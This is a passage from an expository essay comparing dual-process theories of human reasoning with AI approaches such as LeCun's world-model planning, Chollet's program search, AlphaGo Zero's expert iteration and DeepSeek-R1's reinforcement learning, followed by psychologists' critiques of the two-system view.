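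The experiments were very small, with two variables and artificial data. The advantage would also be smaller if people's umbrella habits had changed instead of the weather. More importantly, the argument is about how fast a model adapts, since the reversed model eventually adapts too. Goyal and Bengio accept the general point. They call inductive biases "training data in disguise", say that more data can make up for weak ones, and expect the benefit to shrink on very large datasets. Their conclusion lists scaling up networks among the other ways to close the gap with human thought, which is a much milder position than "insufficient".

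### LeCun's two modes

LeCun, who was then at Meta, proposed a complete design. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that can act in two ways, which he compares to System 1 and System 2. In Mode 1, the agent perceives the state of the world, s[0], and a trained network A, called the policy, immediately produces an action:

a[0] = A(s[0])

Mode 2 uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent imagines a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], …, predicts where they lead, and adds up the cost C of each predicted state. It then looks for the sequence that solves

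minimize C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T])

with s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

where Pred is the world model and T is how far ahead the agent looks. It carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

Suppose a kitchen robot wants a cup on the far side of a hot plate. Each step without the cup adds a penalty of 1, and touching the plate adds another 10. Reaching straight across takes two steps and burns the arm in one of them, for a total penalty of 12. Going around takes four steps, for a total of 4. A Mode 1 policy trained in kitchens with cold plates will probably reach across, but Mode 2 can find the longer path without having been burned before, if its world model predicts the burn.

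This is close to the planning calculation that Daw, Niv and Dayan used for animals, with costs in place of rewards. Engineers have used a similar method, model-predictive control, to control machines for decades. LeCun notes that his agent differs by learning its world model and part of its cost function instead of getting both from an engineer. The fixed part of the cost function covers basic drives such as pain and hunger, or joint strain in a robot. The trained part, called the critic, estimates future costs. Mode 2 also requires something like Stanovich's cognitive decoupling, since the agent has to keep imagined results separate from what it perceives.

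Mode 2 takes a lot of computation, and the agent can plan only one task at a time because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore proposes that after the agent solves a problem in Mode 2, training adjusts the policy until A(s[t]) is close to the action the planner chose at each step. With enough practice, the agent can act well in Mode 1 alone.

In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) describes a module called the configurator, which directs the other modules by setting goals and selecting what perception looks for. Its role resembles that of Baddeley's central executive. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a large task into smaller ones, but he rules out using symbols or logic, because he wants reasoning to use continuous quantities that ordinary network training can adjust.

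LeCun's case against language models is partly about what they predict. In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he explains that a network can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but that nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. He thinks a world model should predict a simplified description that leaves out unpredictable details. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

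In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) lists reasoning, planning, math and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines among the things that language models are not good for, and says that such models cannot approach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model based on his ideas, moved objects it had never seen before when told to. The article also reports that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

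### Chollet's two kinds of abstraction

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, also thinks networks have only one half of intelligence, but he would use discrete symbols, which LeCun rejects, for the other half. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction, both of which start with comparing examples. Value-centric abstraction measures how similar things are on a continuous scale, as when someone recognizes a cat because it looks like other cats. Program-centric abstraction requires an exact match in structure. For example, sorting a list of names and sorting a list of prices are the same procedure, even though the lists look nothing alike.

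Chollet argues that deep learning is very good at reflexive thought and poor at deliberate thought, because training adjusts a network gradually and a program usually can't be nearly right. A sorting procedure with one wrong comparison doesn't reliably produce even a nearly sorted list. Computers can find exact programs by trying combinations of basic operations, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the program's length. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100⁸, or ten thousand trillion, programs that are eight steps long. Chollet proposes using learned intuition to guide the search. If a trained network could narrow each step to three promising operations, only 3⁸, or 6,561, programs would remain.

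From this he predicted that language models would fail at tasks that were really new to them, however large they became. In 2024 he described them as storing many program templates from their training data and applying whichever one fitted, but unable to put together a new one on the spot. He had designed a test for that ability in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver must work out the rule behind a few pairs of colored grids. Early language models did very badly on it.

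In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC, and Chollet called the result a real advance in adapting to new tasks. But he kept his theory. He guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, which are programs of a sort written in English, and so was doing roughly what he had recommended. OpenAI's researchers described o3 as a language model with more reinforcement learning. If they are right, any search takes place within the text the model writes, and training alone produced it. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program search, and he argued in talks that year that general AI would require both kinds of abstraction.

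### Kambhampati's external verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, thinks the structure needed for deliberation belongs outside the model. He and his colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They described a language model as a giant imitation of System 1, and pointed out that it spends about the same amount of computation on each token whether the problem is easy or hard. A system that works this way is probably not working out the hard problems.

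Their evidence came mostly from puzzles about stacking blocks and delivering packages, in which a program can check every step. In their 2023 tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. The models also did much worse when the researchers replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones, although the underlying problem was the same. This suggested that the models were recalling plans that looked suitable. Asking a model to check its own work didn't reliably help, because it was no better at judging plans than at making them.

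In Kambhampati's remedy, called LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and separate programs check whether it works. If they find a fault, the system describes it in a new prompt and the model tries again. On the bat-and-ball problem, a checker would reject 10 cents and report that the total was too high. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of the ordinary block problems but only about 10% of those with the words replaced, so checking did little when the model rarely proposed a good plan. An accepted plan is certain to satisfy the checker's rules. The method therefore suits delivery routes and computer code much better than a decision about changing careers, for which nobody can write a checker.

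Reasoning models soon did better at planning without added structure. Kambhampati and his colleagues found in September 2024 that an early version of OpenAI's o1 solved 98% of ordinary block problems and 53% of those with disguised wording, but only 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had for earlier models.

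### What training supplied without the new structure

These results are a serious problem for the view in its original form. The newer models are still transformers that produce one token at a time, and they differ from earlier ones mainly in their training. LeCun's 2024 list has held up poorly, since developers now routinely train models to use search engines and calculators, and models have become much better at math. The article in Transformer, although it is sympathetic to the skeptics, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

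Goyal and Bengio's own remark about training data suggests why. Text may be unusually rich in the assumptions they wanted to build in, because its writers have already divided the world into nameable things and explained what causes what. A model trained on text about film sets doesn't need a causal module to learn that an open umbrella there is weak evidence of rain.

LeCun replies that systems which search are no longer pure language models. In LeCun and Manyika he describes models that generate many candidate answers while a second network picks the best, and calls this a very primitive form of the search he has in mind. He thinks proper search should compare abstract descriptions of the world instead of strings of words. This reply is partly a matter of definition, because it counts any success at search as a departure from language models. It also fits some systems better than others,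 since a reasoning model can write a single long chain of thought with no second network to judge it. His prediction that models will keep failing on unusual versions of familiar questions is easier to test.

Kambhampati and his colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers builds the verifier's judgments into the model. The external verifier is still necessary, but it is used during training. LeCun's design includes a similar step, in which the results of planning are used to train the policy. In both accounts, a network can learn through practice to do what first required a separate component. This weakens the claim that networks cannot plan to the claim that they cannot learn to plan without something outside them to search or check. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it does not imply that a new kind of network is needed.

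Bengio moved further, writing in the *Financial Times* in November 2024, after the release of o1, that AI might be close to human-level reasoning. His 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" still separates a model of the world from the part that uses it to answer questions, but he now defends that structure mainly as a way to make AI safer.

The original argument has held up best on how much experience a system needs. LeCun points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's driving system, according to Transformer, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison leaves out the teenager's 16 years of watching how objects move, though LeCun would say that people learn their world model in those years. High scores after enormous amounts of training can't settle whether deliberation needs new structure, because Goyal and Bengio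 expected the inductive biases they proposed to matter least when data is plentiful. A better test would follow the umbrella experiment by changing one rule in a world that a model knows well and counting how many examples the model needs to recover.

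## The view that deliberation is fast thinking run for longer

Researchers who hold the opposing view think a network with good reflexes already has most of what deliberation needs. On their account, a person solving a hard problem takes many quick steps, holding the result of each in working memory, where it prompts the next. A network would need somewhere to store its results and a lot of practice at choosing the next step, but no new kind of machinery. The idea had its first big successes in board games, several years before reasoning models.

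### Fast and slow play in board games

An experienced Go player sees a few good moves at a glance and then reads ahead to check them. Reading ahead also improves the player's intuition, so the better move comes to mind sooner the next time. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned this cycle into a training method called expert iteration, which they explicitly modelled on System 1 and System 2.

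They tried it on Hex, a game in which one player tries to link the top and bottom edges of the board with an unbroken chain of stones and the other tries to link the left and right edges. The fast player, called the apprentice, is a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. The slow player, called the expert, is a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of continuations from the current position and keeps count of which moves lead to wins. Training repeats four steps:

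1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which produces a stock of positions.
2. The expert searches ahead from these positions and records how often it tried each move.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice's probabilities to decide which moves to examine first.

Unless the apprentice network guided the expert search, it could do little better than match the expert it started with. The first Hex network learned from a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, and became about as strong as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. When Anthony and his coauthors used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later in training, apprentices that moved without any search beat earlier experts that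 searched.

DeepMind developed the same method independently for Go and, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate, used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It started with random moves and knew only the rules. Its network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move, along with a value v that estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. In each simulation it keeps following the move a with the highest score

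Q(a) + u × p(a) / (1 + N(a))

until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network evaluates. Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond that move, N(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and u sets how much weight the network's probability gets.

Suppose u is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. These are also their initial scores, so the search tries A first. If two tries at A lead to positions with an average value of −0.2, A's score falls to −0.2 + 0.6/3 = 0. That is below B's score of 0.1, so the search tries B next. A bad reflexive judgement by the network therefore slows the search but doesn't determine which move it chooses.

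The share of simulations that went to each move, π(a), then becomes a target for the network. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the eventual result of the game, 1 or −1. (The full formula has another term, which keeps the network's internal numbers small.) The first part is smallest when v predicts the result, and the second is smallest when p matches the search. If the search went to B in 1,200 simulations and to A in 400, the network learns to give B a probability near 0.75 and A a probability near 0.25, and later searches start from there.

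After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues tested the network with and without search. Its Elo rating was 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, a lead of 2,130 points implies odds of roughly 200,000 to 1, although nobody played enough games to check.

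That is a large gap within one model, but the lower rating is also high. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 while searching with 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a network that did not look ahead at all was almost as strong, because it had been trained to copy the results of searches. DeepMind soon extended the approach to other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

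The network's role in the search suggests a partial answer to Fodor's relevance problem. A Go player can have more than 300 legal moves, and a search that treated them all equally could not look many moves ahead. The network, trained on earlier searches, picks out the few worth examining. People may learn to notice what matters in a similar way. Go is an easy case, though, because the rules determine every possible move.

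Supporters of added structure can also cite AlphaGo Zero. Engineers wrote the search procedure and gave it the exact rules of Go, so the system learned only the fast part. The design is close to LeCun's planner, with the rules of the game as a perfect world model. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that fast and slow thinking can improve each other, but not that a network can learn to do the slow part itself.

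### Language models that learn to take their time

Language models provide better evidence on that point, because they can do the slow part by writing. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the model PaLM a prompt containing a few worked examples with the steps written out. PaLM wrote out its own steps in the same way, and its score on grade-school math word problems rose from about 18% to 57%. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised another model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79% without any examples, by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

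This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, does not change the network, so the improvement came entirely from the written steps. But the models had not been trained to reason this way, and their steps often contained errors.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to write long chains of thought. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model. The AIME is an American competition for strong high school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Accuracy rose with more training and with more computation per question. OpenAI published few details of the method.

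The Chinese company DeepSeek published many more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it math, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The instructions told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but not how to reason. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the training procedure gave each answer i an advantage

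A(i) = [ r(i) − mean of the group's rewards ] / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r(i) is the answer's reward. Leaving aside a bonus for following the format, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model writes four answers, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training then makes every token in the correct answers somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely, with limits on the size of each update. If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare.

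The reward does not depend on the steps, so a chain that reaches the right answer through a mistake gets the same reward as a sound one. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that group about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16.

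DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers had it answer each problem several times and took the most common answer. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%, the figure from the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9%.) This stage of training did not require a search program or worked solutions.

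R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, to thousands of tokens. After 8,200 training steps, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the average length and the score jumped. We would expect this if deliberation is fast thinking run for longer, although the researchers did not train a second copy with the old limit for comparison.

The longer answers contained more checking and attempts at other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common, which DeepSeek described as an "aha moment" for the model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team reduced its use of such humanlike descriptions after peer review. A stronger reason for caution is that models sometimes check and correct themselves before any reinforcement learning, as several research groups found in 2025. Reinforcement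 learning may therefore have made this behavior more frequent in R1-Zero rather than created it.

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, first on several thousand readable examples and then with an extra reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly lowered its performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

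Not everyone in the industry thinks reasoning models have completed the move from System 1 to System 2. Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, still regards it as AI's next milestone, according to *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* (Lee, 2026).

### Turning slow answers into fast ones

AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by imitating slow search. Developers of language models use a related method called distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's written solutions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model, and that two of the distilled models outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on math and coding.

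DeepSeek also improved R1 by training it on the results of its own slow thinking, as in expert iteration. In the third of the four training stages that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, the model wrote many candidate answers, and the researchers kept the best. They added examples of other kinds of writing and trained the model further on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.

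In both cases the student still writes a long chain of thought, so it has learned to deliberate. AlphaGo Zero's network instead learned to play without deliberating. To get the same result with a language model, researchers have to train it to give only the final answer.

In 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a model to immediately give answers it had first reached by various slow methods. They used only the answers on which repeated attempts agreed. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, the model's immediate answers went from 30% correct to 98%, much better than the slow method that had supplied the training data. But the approach failed on grade-school math problems, where the model still needed to write out its steps.

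Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber had more success with arithmetic in the same year. They first trained a model to write out all its steps, then removed the steps a few at a time. A small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. Ordinary training on answers alone had failed beyond four-digit numbers.

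A model that has absorbed the steps of multiplication can multiply by reflex, but it still has to work through other kinds of problems. When people learn to do mentally what they once did on paper, the gain is also usually narrow. This fits the idea that deliberate thought is made of reflexes and can become one, at least where the same procedure works every time.

### Reflexes joined by working memory

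Kaj Sotala makes a similar argument about people in a 2019 essay, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. He starts from Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberate thought, which depends on working memory, and concludes, as they don't, that slow thinking is a chain of fast steps. To multiply 17 by 24, he might first notice that 10 × 24 is 240, which comes to him about as automatically as 2 + 2 = 4. Working memory then holds the 240 and the rest of the problem while another automatic step supplies the next piece.

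Arithmetic is a convenient example, so Sotala also goes through the first ten examples of System 2 in Kahneman's book. Counting the letter "a" on a page combines quick recognition of each one with a running total in working memory. Walking faster than feels natural involves repeatedly comparing the current speed with the intended one, and each comparison is automatic. He is unsure how to break down one example, searching memory to identify a surprising sound.

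Sotala thinks some components belong specifically to deliberate thought, including the memory stores, the means of changing their contents and, possibly, rules that determine which automatic process to start next. Much of his explanation depends on these rules. On his account, a person who multiplies 17 by 24 has learned to split up numbers when faced with such a problem, and recognizing when a rule applies is itself automatic. This avoids the homunculus problem because no inner agent has to choose the rule.

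However, his breakdowns rely heavily on introspection, which is an unreliable guide to how thoughts get into working memory. The essay also explains only briefly how people learn the rules. Training like R1-Zero's shows one way a system could learn them, by trying many chains of thought and keeping the habits that tend to lead to correct answers.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* similarly proposes that deliberation is "a specific, learned habit of thought". In this theory, a person's brain contains something like a language model that predicts what comes next. For the bat-and-ball problem, it may predict two continuations, "10 cents" and an equation. If their probabilities are 95% and 5%, the uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, and if they are equally likely, it is 1 bit. The theory identifies high uncertainty with the sense of conflict that people often have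 on such problems, even when they answer wrongly. People have learned to respond to this feeling by thinking in steps. Botvinick's conflict signal has a similar role in the Stroop task.

The theory also explains why people deliberate less well while remembering a string of digits. Rehearsing the digits repeatedly takes over the small workspace that a chain of thought needs. This interrupts a long chain but leaves time for a short, practiced response. Even a rule of logic can become a practiced response with enough repetition. Someone who has learned that the ground gets wet when it rains can hear that it is raining and conclude that the ground is wet without any apparent reasoning.

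This proposal is theoretical and includes no new experiments on people. Other theories share some of its predictions. For example, a theory with a separate deliberate system that needs working memory would also predict that remembering digits interferes with deliberation. The proposal's claim about learning is stronger, because it implies that the right training can create a habit of deliberating.

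### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning?

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that reinforcement learning taught it new ways to reason or made it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these explanations apart by giving models many attempts at each problem.

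The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters.

| | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | over 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

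The trained model is far better on a single attempt. But the base model can solve both problems given enough attempts, and the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, on math, coding and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose steadily from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

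Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, especially in math. Someone who guesses AIME answers at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The researchers therefore read the base model's chains for the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of the six AIME problems that they could judge clearly. The results for code were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

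On two AIME problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practiced, worked within the base model's abilities, while distillation could add new ones from a stronger teacher.

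Later in 2025, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du found further support for this without additional training. They chose a base model's words with a slower method that favors answers with a high overall probability under the model. With this method, its math scores came close to those of the same model after reinforcement learning.

If this is right, a base model has already learned to deliberate from the reasoning that people wrote down, and reinforcement learning makes it do so reliably. Deliberation would still consist of many fast steps, but the model could draw on only a limited set of chains of reasoning. AlphaGo Zero had no such limit, because when a network plays itself one side always wins, even if both play at random, so it always has a result to learn from. A language model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

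The conclusion depends partly on whether pass@k is a good measure of ability. A person who gave 256 different answers to a question, one of them right, would not usually get credit for knowing how to solve it. Reliability is a large part of what people mean by reasoning ability, and reinforcement learning clearly improves it. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues raised a narrower objection, counting an attempt as successful only if another language model judged both the answer and the steps to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even at large k. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found when they read the chains of thought themselves, a check that covered few problems but did not depend on an automatic judge.

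Other replies reported different results from different training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt, but on some math tests it still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck found that the usual training rule favors correct answers that the model already considers likely. When they gave unlikely correct answers a larger reward, the model could prove more theorems in many attempts.

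A September 2025 result from Lifan Yuan and colleagues best fits the idea that deliberation is a chain of reflexes. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names, so it could not have seen them combined in its training text. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practiced and could solve some problems that needed three or more operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to copy correct solutions to the two-step problems. If slow thought is many fast steps in a useful order, then learning to put familiar steps in a new order counts as learning to reason, though a skeptic could object that the model already had all the parts.

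*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder. Under the formula for advantage, a model that never solves a hard problem learns nothing from it, but practice on easier ones may raise its chances enough to produce an occasional success, which training can then reinforce. Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues used a similar idea in 2025, giving a model the beginning of a worked solution and showing less of the solution as the model improved. Both approaches need someone to supply the easier problems or partial solutions, so a model that gets beyond its base this way does so with outside help.

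## The view that thought does not divide into two systems

Researchers who want to add structure to networks and those who want to run them for longer disagree about how to get from one kind of thought to the other, but both accept that there are two kinds. Some psychologists reject this division. Magda Osman argued in 2004 that the evidence for two systems is equally consistent with one, and in 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul called that evidence insufficient. Evans and Stanovich quote both criticisms at the start of their defense of the distinction, along with Gerd Gigerenzer's complaint that dual-process theories are a step backwards from precise theories to vague ones.

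Gigerenzer and Arie Kruglanski proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from applying rules, and differ only in how complex the rules are and how easily they come to mind. On this account, someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem has followed a simple rule, subtracting the smaller amount from the larger, while someone who answers 5 cents has followed a more complex one.

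### Four properties that come apart

David Melnikoff and John Bargh, psychologists at Yale, argued against the division in 2018. On the two-system view, deliberate thought is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient (it uses up attention), and reflexive thought is the opposite in all four respects. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that these properties don't reliably occur together. The two-system view allows only two of the 16 ways that four yes-or-no properties can combine.

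They used the bat-and-ball problem as an example. People think of 10 cents because they are trying to answer the question, so the process is intentional. But they can't stop that answer from coming to mind, so it is also uncontrollable. This standard example of reflexive thought therefore has a property of deliberate thought as well as one of reflexive thought. Skilled typing combines the properties differently. A typist means to type and can stop at any letter, but can hold a conversation while typing and may be unable to say where a particular key is.

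Such examples show that the four properties don't always go together, but the properties might still be correlated. To find out, researchers would have to measure all four across a wide range of mental processes, and Melnikoff and Bargh said that nobody had shown such a correlation. They also thought that the properties were poorly defined. For example, the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right were conscious of where each pair was but not of how its position affected them, so it is unclear whether to call the process conscious. Researchers who assume that the properties go together may also overlook gaps in the evidence, such as when they show that a bias is unconscious and take it to be uncontrollable without testing that.

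In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that current theories do not require the properties to align. Evans and Stanovich had already described most of the usual features as typical correlates. The group argued that a dual-process theory needs only one dichotomy, and that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked assumptions that current theorists had explicitly rejected.

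Melnikoff and Bargh answered that hardly any other supporters of dual-process theory had rejected them, and that the group's own members kept returning to them. They quoted Pennycook, who in 2015 had called Type 1 processes "intuitive, fast, autonomous, and high capacity". They added that a theory could not predict anything if its one defining feature was unrelated to any other.

That last charge is too strong, because experimenters can test the narrow definition. If deliberate thought depends on working memory, remembering a string of digits should disrupt some kinds of thinking much more than others. But the narrow definition still has a smaller alignment problem, because it describes reflexive processing as both autonomous and light on working memory, and these two features don't always occur together. Worry, for example, can start involuntarily and still take up a lot of working memory.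 If such cases are common, even the narrow definition leaves out a good part of mental life.

### Correct answers that come first

The standard account also claims that a tempting wrong answer comes first and that people who get the problem right have corrected it. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* by asking for two answers to each problem. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer.

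The researchers ran four online experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, they only told participants to answer quickly. In the second, participants had three seconds for their first answer. In the third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots while answering, and the fourth combined the deadline with the dots. Dual-process theory doesn't specify how fast a reflexive answer has to be, so the researchers based the deadline on how long another group took just to read the problems and click on an answer.

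They used two kinds of problem. In the first, participants were told about a group of, for example, 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and had to say whether a member described as "funny" was probably an accountant or a clown. The correct answer is an accountant, unless a clown is at least 199 times as likely as an accountant to be described that way. In the second, participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The results for problems with a tempting wrong answer were as follows.

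| First answer | Final answer | Group problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the group problems, 74.8% of the correct final answers followed a correct first answer, and on the logic problems 87.6% did. The shares were similar in the fourth experiment, about 76% and 92%, but participants in that experiment had to remember the dots during the second answer too, which may have prevented some corrections.

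Each problem had only two possible answers, so some of the correct first answers were probably lucky guesses. We can estimate how many from the control problems, in which the tempting answer was also correct. Suppose that everyone either gave the tempting answer or guessed at random. Guessing would then produce right answers to the harder problems as often as it produced wrong answers to the control problems. First answers to the control problems were wrong about 7% of the time for groups and 23% for logic, while first answers to the harder problems were right 33% and 46% of the time. Guessing could therefore account for about half of the correct first answers on the logic problems, but only about a fifth on the group problems.

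The group problems are also better evidence because their numbers appeared only when the three seconds began. In the logic problems, participants saw both premises before the three seconds began and could have started reasoning about them.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews later experiments that found the same pattern with the bat-and-ball problem, which Bago and De Neys had not tested. People who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had often given it at first. Those who were right at first often struggled to justify their answer when asked, but they did better after time to think. Deliberation may therefore often help people explain a correct answer that they already have.

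Deliberation still changed some answers. In the 2017 experiments, people who changed their answer had been less confident in their first one and took longer over the second, as the standard account predicts. De Neys also cites a large 2020 study by M. Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, in which limiting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. This drop is smaller than one would expect if correct answers depended on deliberation.

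These experiments show that both kinds of thought can reach the same answer, but not that they are the same process. De Neys makes this point with 3 × 10, which an adult knows by heart and a child may work out by adding three tens.

### What starts and stops deliberation

De Neys uses the term "exclusivity" for the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. He argues that this assumption also makes it hard to explain how a person knows when to switch from intuition to deliberation. A common explanation is that people start to deliberate when their intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one. But if only deliberation can produce the deliberate answer, a person must already have deliberated to notice the conflict. Adding a third system to detect conflicts doesn't help, because that system would need the deliberate answer too.

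De Neys's solution is that both answers can occur to a person intuitively, with different strengths. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation starts when U passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" has a strength of 0.3, U is 0.4 and the person answers 10 cents without further thought. If "5 cents" has a strength of 0.8, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. Checking the sum might then reduce the strength of "10 cents" to 0.3. That would lower U to 0.5, and deliberation would end. Like Botvinick's conflict signal in the Stroop task, this requires no inner agent.

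The formula is a first attempt, and De Neys points out that two faint intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the faint pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But if a problem is so unfamiliar that it prompts no intuitions, the original formula gives the maximum uncertainty of 1, while the revised one gives 0, so the person would never start to think about it.

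The model also has to account for where correct intuitions come from. De Neys thinks that some deliberate procedures, such as comparing fractions, become automatic with practice, though he says there is little direct evidence for this so far. People may instead rely on superficial features that usually go with valid arguments, in which case they would get their first answers right without understanding the logic.

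De Neys does not reject the distinction between intuition and deliberation, and says his criticisms apply whether the two differ in kind or in degree. But his criticisms remove one of the main reasons for believing in two systems, which was that only deliberation could get hard problems right. He also accepts that experiments can never completely rule out exclusivity, because its defenders can always say that participants deliberated a little before the deadline. The boundary between intuition and deliberation is hard to test because there is no agreed minimum of time or memory that deliberation needs.

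### Reasoning as a kind of intuition

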